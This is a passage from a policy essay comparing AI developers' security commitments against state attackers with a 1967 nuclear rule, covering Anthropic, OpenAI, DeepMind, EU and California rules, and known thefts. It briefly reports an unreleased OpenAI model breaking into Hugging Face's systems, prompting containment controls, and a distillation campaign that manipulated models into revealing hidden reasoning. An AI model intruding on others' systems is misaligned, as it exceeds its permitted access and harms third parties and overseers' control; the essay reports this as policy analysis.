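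Critics of the rewrite included Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic's defence is that it got less help than the old promise assumed. In the earlier policy, it had acknowledged that a single company might be unable to defend against states and expected governments to join in, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. By 2026 Anthropic thought that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone.

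In 2025 Anthropic excluded the strongest states because it thought they would gain little from a theft. A year later, its main reason for not promising to stop them was that stopping them might be impossible. That is much closer to what the AEC said about Cuban bombers.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI does not specify whether its security controls should withstand attacks by states. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for any model with "High" capabilities, including layered defences, strict limits on access and independent audits. These should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to the FSB. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, asked the company to specify which attackers it planned to withstand, as Anthropic had.

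For the next level, "Critical", OpenAI set a stricter condition, which was that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

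In August, OpenAI let some training and testing for Astra continue under new, stricter controls and kept much of the rest on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The controls were meant mainly to contain OpenAI's own models rather than to keep out spies, because in July one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some measures help with both, such as cutting research computers off from the internet and reducing the number of people and programs with standing access.

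Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework. Even under the 2025 version, AiNews noted, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyber attacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers. But it described these levels as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not follow them if others did not. Anthropic adopted much the same position a year later.

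Both companies have a point about competition. If one developer guards its model and a rival has an equally dangerous one stolen, the thief is just as well off. This argument is strongest when the models are about equally good, because a state that could steal only the second-best model would still lack some of the best model's capabilities.

### What the law asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must set a security goal naming the attackers it means to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. A March 2025 draft set a minimum of SL3. The final code dropped that minimum and lets each company decide whether it expects an attack by a foreign state.

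California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by "internal or external parties". The law makes no exception for enemies of the United States, but it sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply with security that would not delay an intelligence service for long, provided it described that security truthfully and followed its framework.

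OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) responds to both. It lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs for unreleased weights, and staff screening and monitoring against insider threats. Its security section does not mention foreign states, but the document is only a public summary of what OpenAI does under the EU code, and the full version may be more specific.

The two regimes also differ in what a company must report. Under the EU code, it should report a serious breach involving its weights within five days of learning of it. Under the Californian law, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and quietly studied it, the theft might therefore never appear in California's reports.

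Federal policy has required even less of the companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected the weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, directed defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence officials to work with developers on threats such as hackers and insiders. This cooperation is a useful start, but it does not oblige anyone to protect a model that the company cannot.

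None of these measures makes a particular agency responsible for defending against attackers that a company cannot be expected to stop. Section 50.13 does not assign the plant's defense to anyone either, but the AEC said in 1967 that it was relying on the armed forces and the internal security agencies.

### What attackers are known to have taken

The best-documented theft was by an employee. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had taken thousands of pages on the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, but no model weights. According to prosecutors, he copied the text into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this over about a year, using no new method of attack. Anthropic's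 2025 standard did not cover insiders like him, who already had access to what they stole.

Outsiders may hear little about intrusions at AI developers. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year later from the New York Times.

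Most of the recent accusations concern *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) named six Chinese companies. The three American agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid the companies' identities. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

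State awareness is a much weaker form of involvement than state direction, and distillation is much less serious than stealing weights. The companies mostly used the models as paying customers do, though on an enormous scale and in breach of the terms of use. They still had to train their own imitations of the models. Nuclear plant operators have no comparable problem, because nobody can learn to build a reactor by buying its electricity.

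According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, people in one campaign had manipulated its models since early July 2026 into reproducing the hidden reasoning behind their answers, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI connected part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, one of the six companies, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

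The agencies' response was to alert companies and recommend countermeasures. This was much like the government's response to the Wolf Creek intrusion.

None of these cases involved copying a leading model's weights. The companies' security may have worked, states may have found distillation cheaper, or a theft may have gone undetected.

### Does the AEC's reasoning carry over?

Anthropic modelled its first safety levels loosely on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The companies did not take their positions on state-level attackers from nuclear law, and neither Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework compares a developer's duties with those of a nuclear operator. Any parallel with 50.13 therefore depends on how well the AEC's three reasons apply to AI developers: that a company could not practicably defend itself, that defence was the nation's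 job, and that the subject was too secret for a public hearing.

The first reason applies well to SL5, the highest security level. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* goes through the possible attacks one by one before concluding that SL5 was out of reach, while the AEC did less analysis before calling protection against modern weapons impracticable. But the objection to the AEC's argument also applies here, because a company that cannot reach SL5 may still be able to reach SL3 or SL4. In 2025 Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, which is expensive but clearly possible.

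Some defences also work without anyone predicting the attack. The weights of a large model make a very big file, so a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. Suppose the file is one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying would take

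$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 93 \text{ days}$$

That would give the company three months to notice the theft, whatever flaw the thief had used to get in. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. A state might still steal the file by compressing it, finding several ways out or persuading an employee to carry out a disk, but the limit makes theft slower for every attacker.

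The second reason applies only partly. As at Wolf Creek, the government cannot take over the defence of computers that a company controls, but it can supply things the company cannot buy, such as warnings from its spies and checks of staff against intelligence files.

The AEC's claim that the whole nation shared the risk is more convincing for AI than it was for reactors, whose neighbours would suffer most from an attack. If someone used a stolen model to make a weapon or attack a power grid, the victims could be anywhere, including in countries that had no say in the company's security. This is a good argument for spending public money on protection, but a weaker one for excusing the company, which chose to build the model and profits from it.

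Secrecy is the easiest of the three to deal with. A developer should not publish the layout of its network, but it can disclose whom it means to stop without disclosing how, as RAND's levels and Anthropic's list of excluded attackers show. The NRC tells the public less, since it keeps the number of attackers in the DBT secret.

If a risk report on Anthropic's most capable models leaves out information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk, the company promises to show a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer, who then publishes an assessment. By contrast, the NRC did not show its secret studies even to the judges in the 2009 case about air attack. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company, and no reviewer can make it change anything.

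### Copying a model and attacking a reactor

A reactor accident can make land dangerous for years, but it happens in one place, and the authorities can move people away. Stolen model weights cannot be recovered, because the thief can copy them and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Once its weights are stolen, an AI developer therefore has little equivalent to the measures that limit damage after an attack on a reactor, such as the NRC's plans for large fires.

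A theft of model weights may also go unnoticed, because a company still has its weights after someone copies them. By contrast, everyone would know if a missile hit Turkey Point, and a nuclear plant that loses material can find that its stock is short. This makes it hard to tell good security from bad security whose failures haven't been detected, and an AI company can wrongly believe for years that its security is good.

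AI developers need no licence to train a model, and no regulator gives them a DBT or stages mock attacks on them the way the NRC does for nuclear plants. Companies hire outside experts to try to break in, but no federal agency tracks the results as the NRC tracked those of guards in the 1990s, when many failed its tests. Companies can also rewrite their own standards. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, giving reasons for each, whereas changing 50.13 would take a public rulemaking.

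AI developers can slow down, an option that nuclear operators mostly lack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company accepted "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by committing the company to delete a model's weights if it could not give the model ASL-3 security, even by moving it to an isolated network. Nuclear operators have no equivalent option, because shutting down a reactor leaves the radioactive material inside.

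### Must companies wait until they are ready?

One position is that a company should not build a model until it can protect the model from anyone who would do great harm with it. This was the idea behind Anthropic's original promise, and OpenAI's condition for Critical models is similar. The argument for this position is that the company creates the danger and is the only one that can choose not to. The rule also gives the company a strong reason to invest in security early, as the SL5 Standard recommends, because otherwise it will have to stop development.

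Anthropic now argues against making such a promise alone, because if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protection will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument against slowing down is serious, but it is weaker when a rival can steal the work. If a company races ahead of a foreign rival with security that the rival's government can defeat, it loses part of its lead to that rival. Slowing down to fix the security may therefore give up less of the lead than it seems to. The argument is stronger when the competitor is a careless American company, which gains from every month that Anthropic waits and would not have to steal anything.

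A second position is that the state must supply the protection, because only a state can match another state's resources. The gap between SL3 and SL5 supports this. An SL5 operation may cost $1 billion, and an attacker who can spend that much on one target can also afford to fail repeatedly. Nevo's proposal for a national sprint partly reflects this position. But relying on the state has disappointed in practice. The AEC relied on the armed forces without checking that they could defend Turkey Point, and Anthropic expected government help, which was slow to come. Government protection would also come with conditions, perhaps including control over who may work on a model or use it, and some people would fear such conditions more than the theft.

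Many in the industry prefer a third position, that companies and the state should share the work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan*, from April 2026, calls cybersecurity "a team effort" and lists government agencies, software providers and cloud companies among the defenders. The list describes fairly well who has the necessary skills. But a shared duty can easily end up with no one responsible for it, as Huntington's letter about submarine missiles showed.

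Sharing responsibility for defence between developers and the state seems to work best if somebody specifies where each side's duty ends, as the IAEA recommends for nuclear plants. RAND's security levels would make this fairly easy. A regulator could require developers of the most dangerous models to reach SL4, which private companies may reasonably be able to do, and name an agency to help defend against the operations that only SL5 would stop. If the agency was not ready, the company could delay training its next model. The AEC had a similar option in 1967, when it could have withheld the permits for Turkey Point until someone had checked the air defences over southern Florida.
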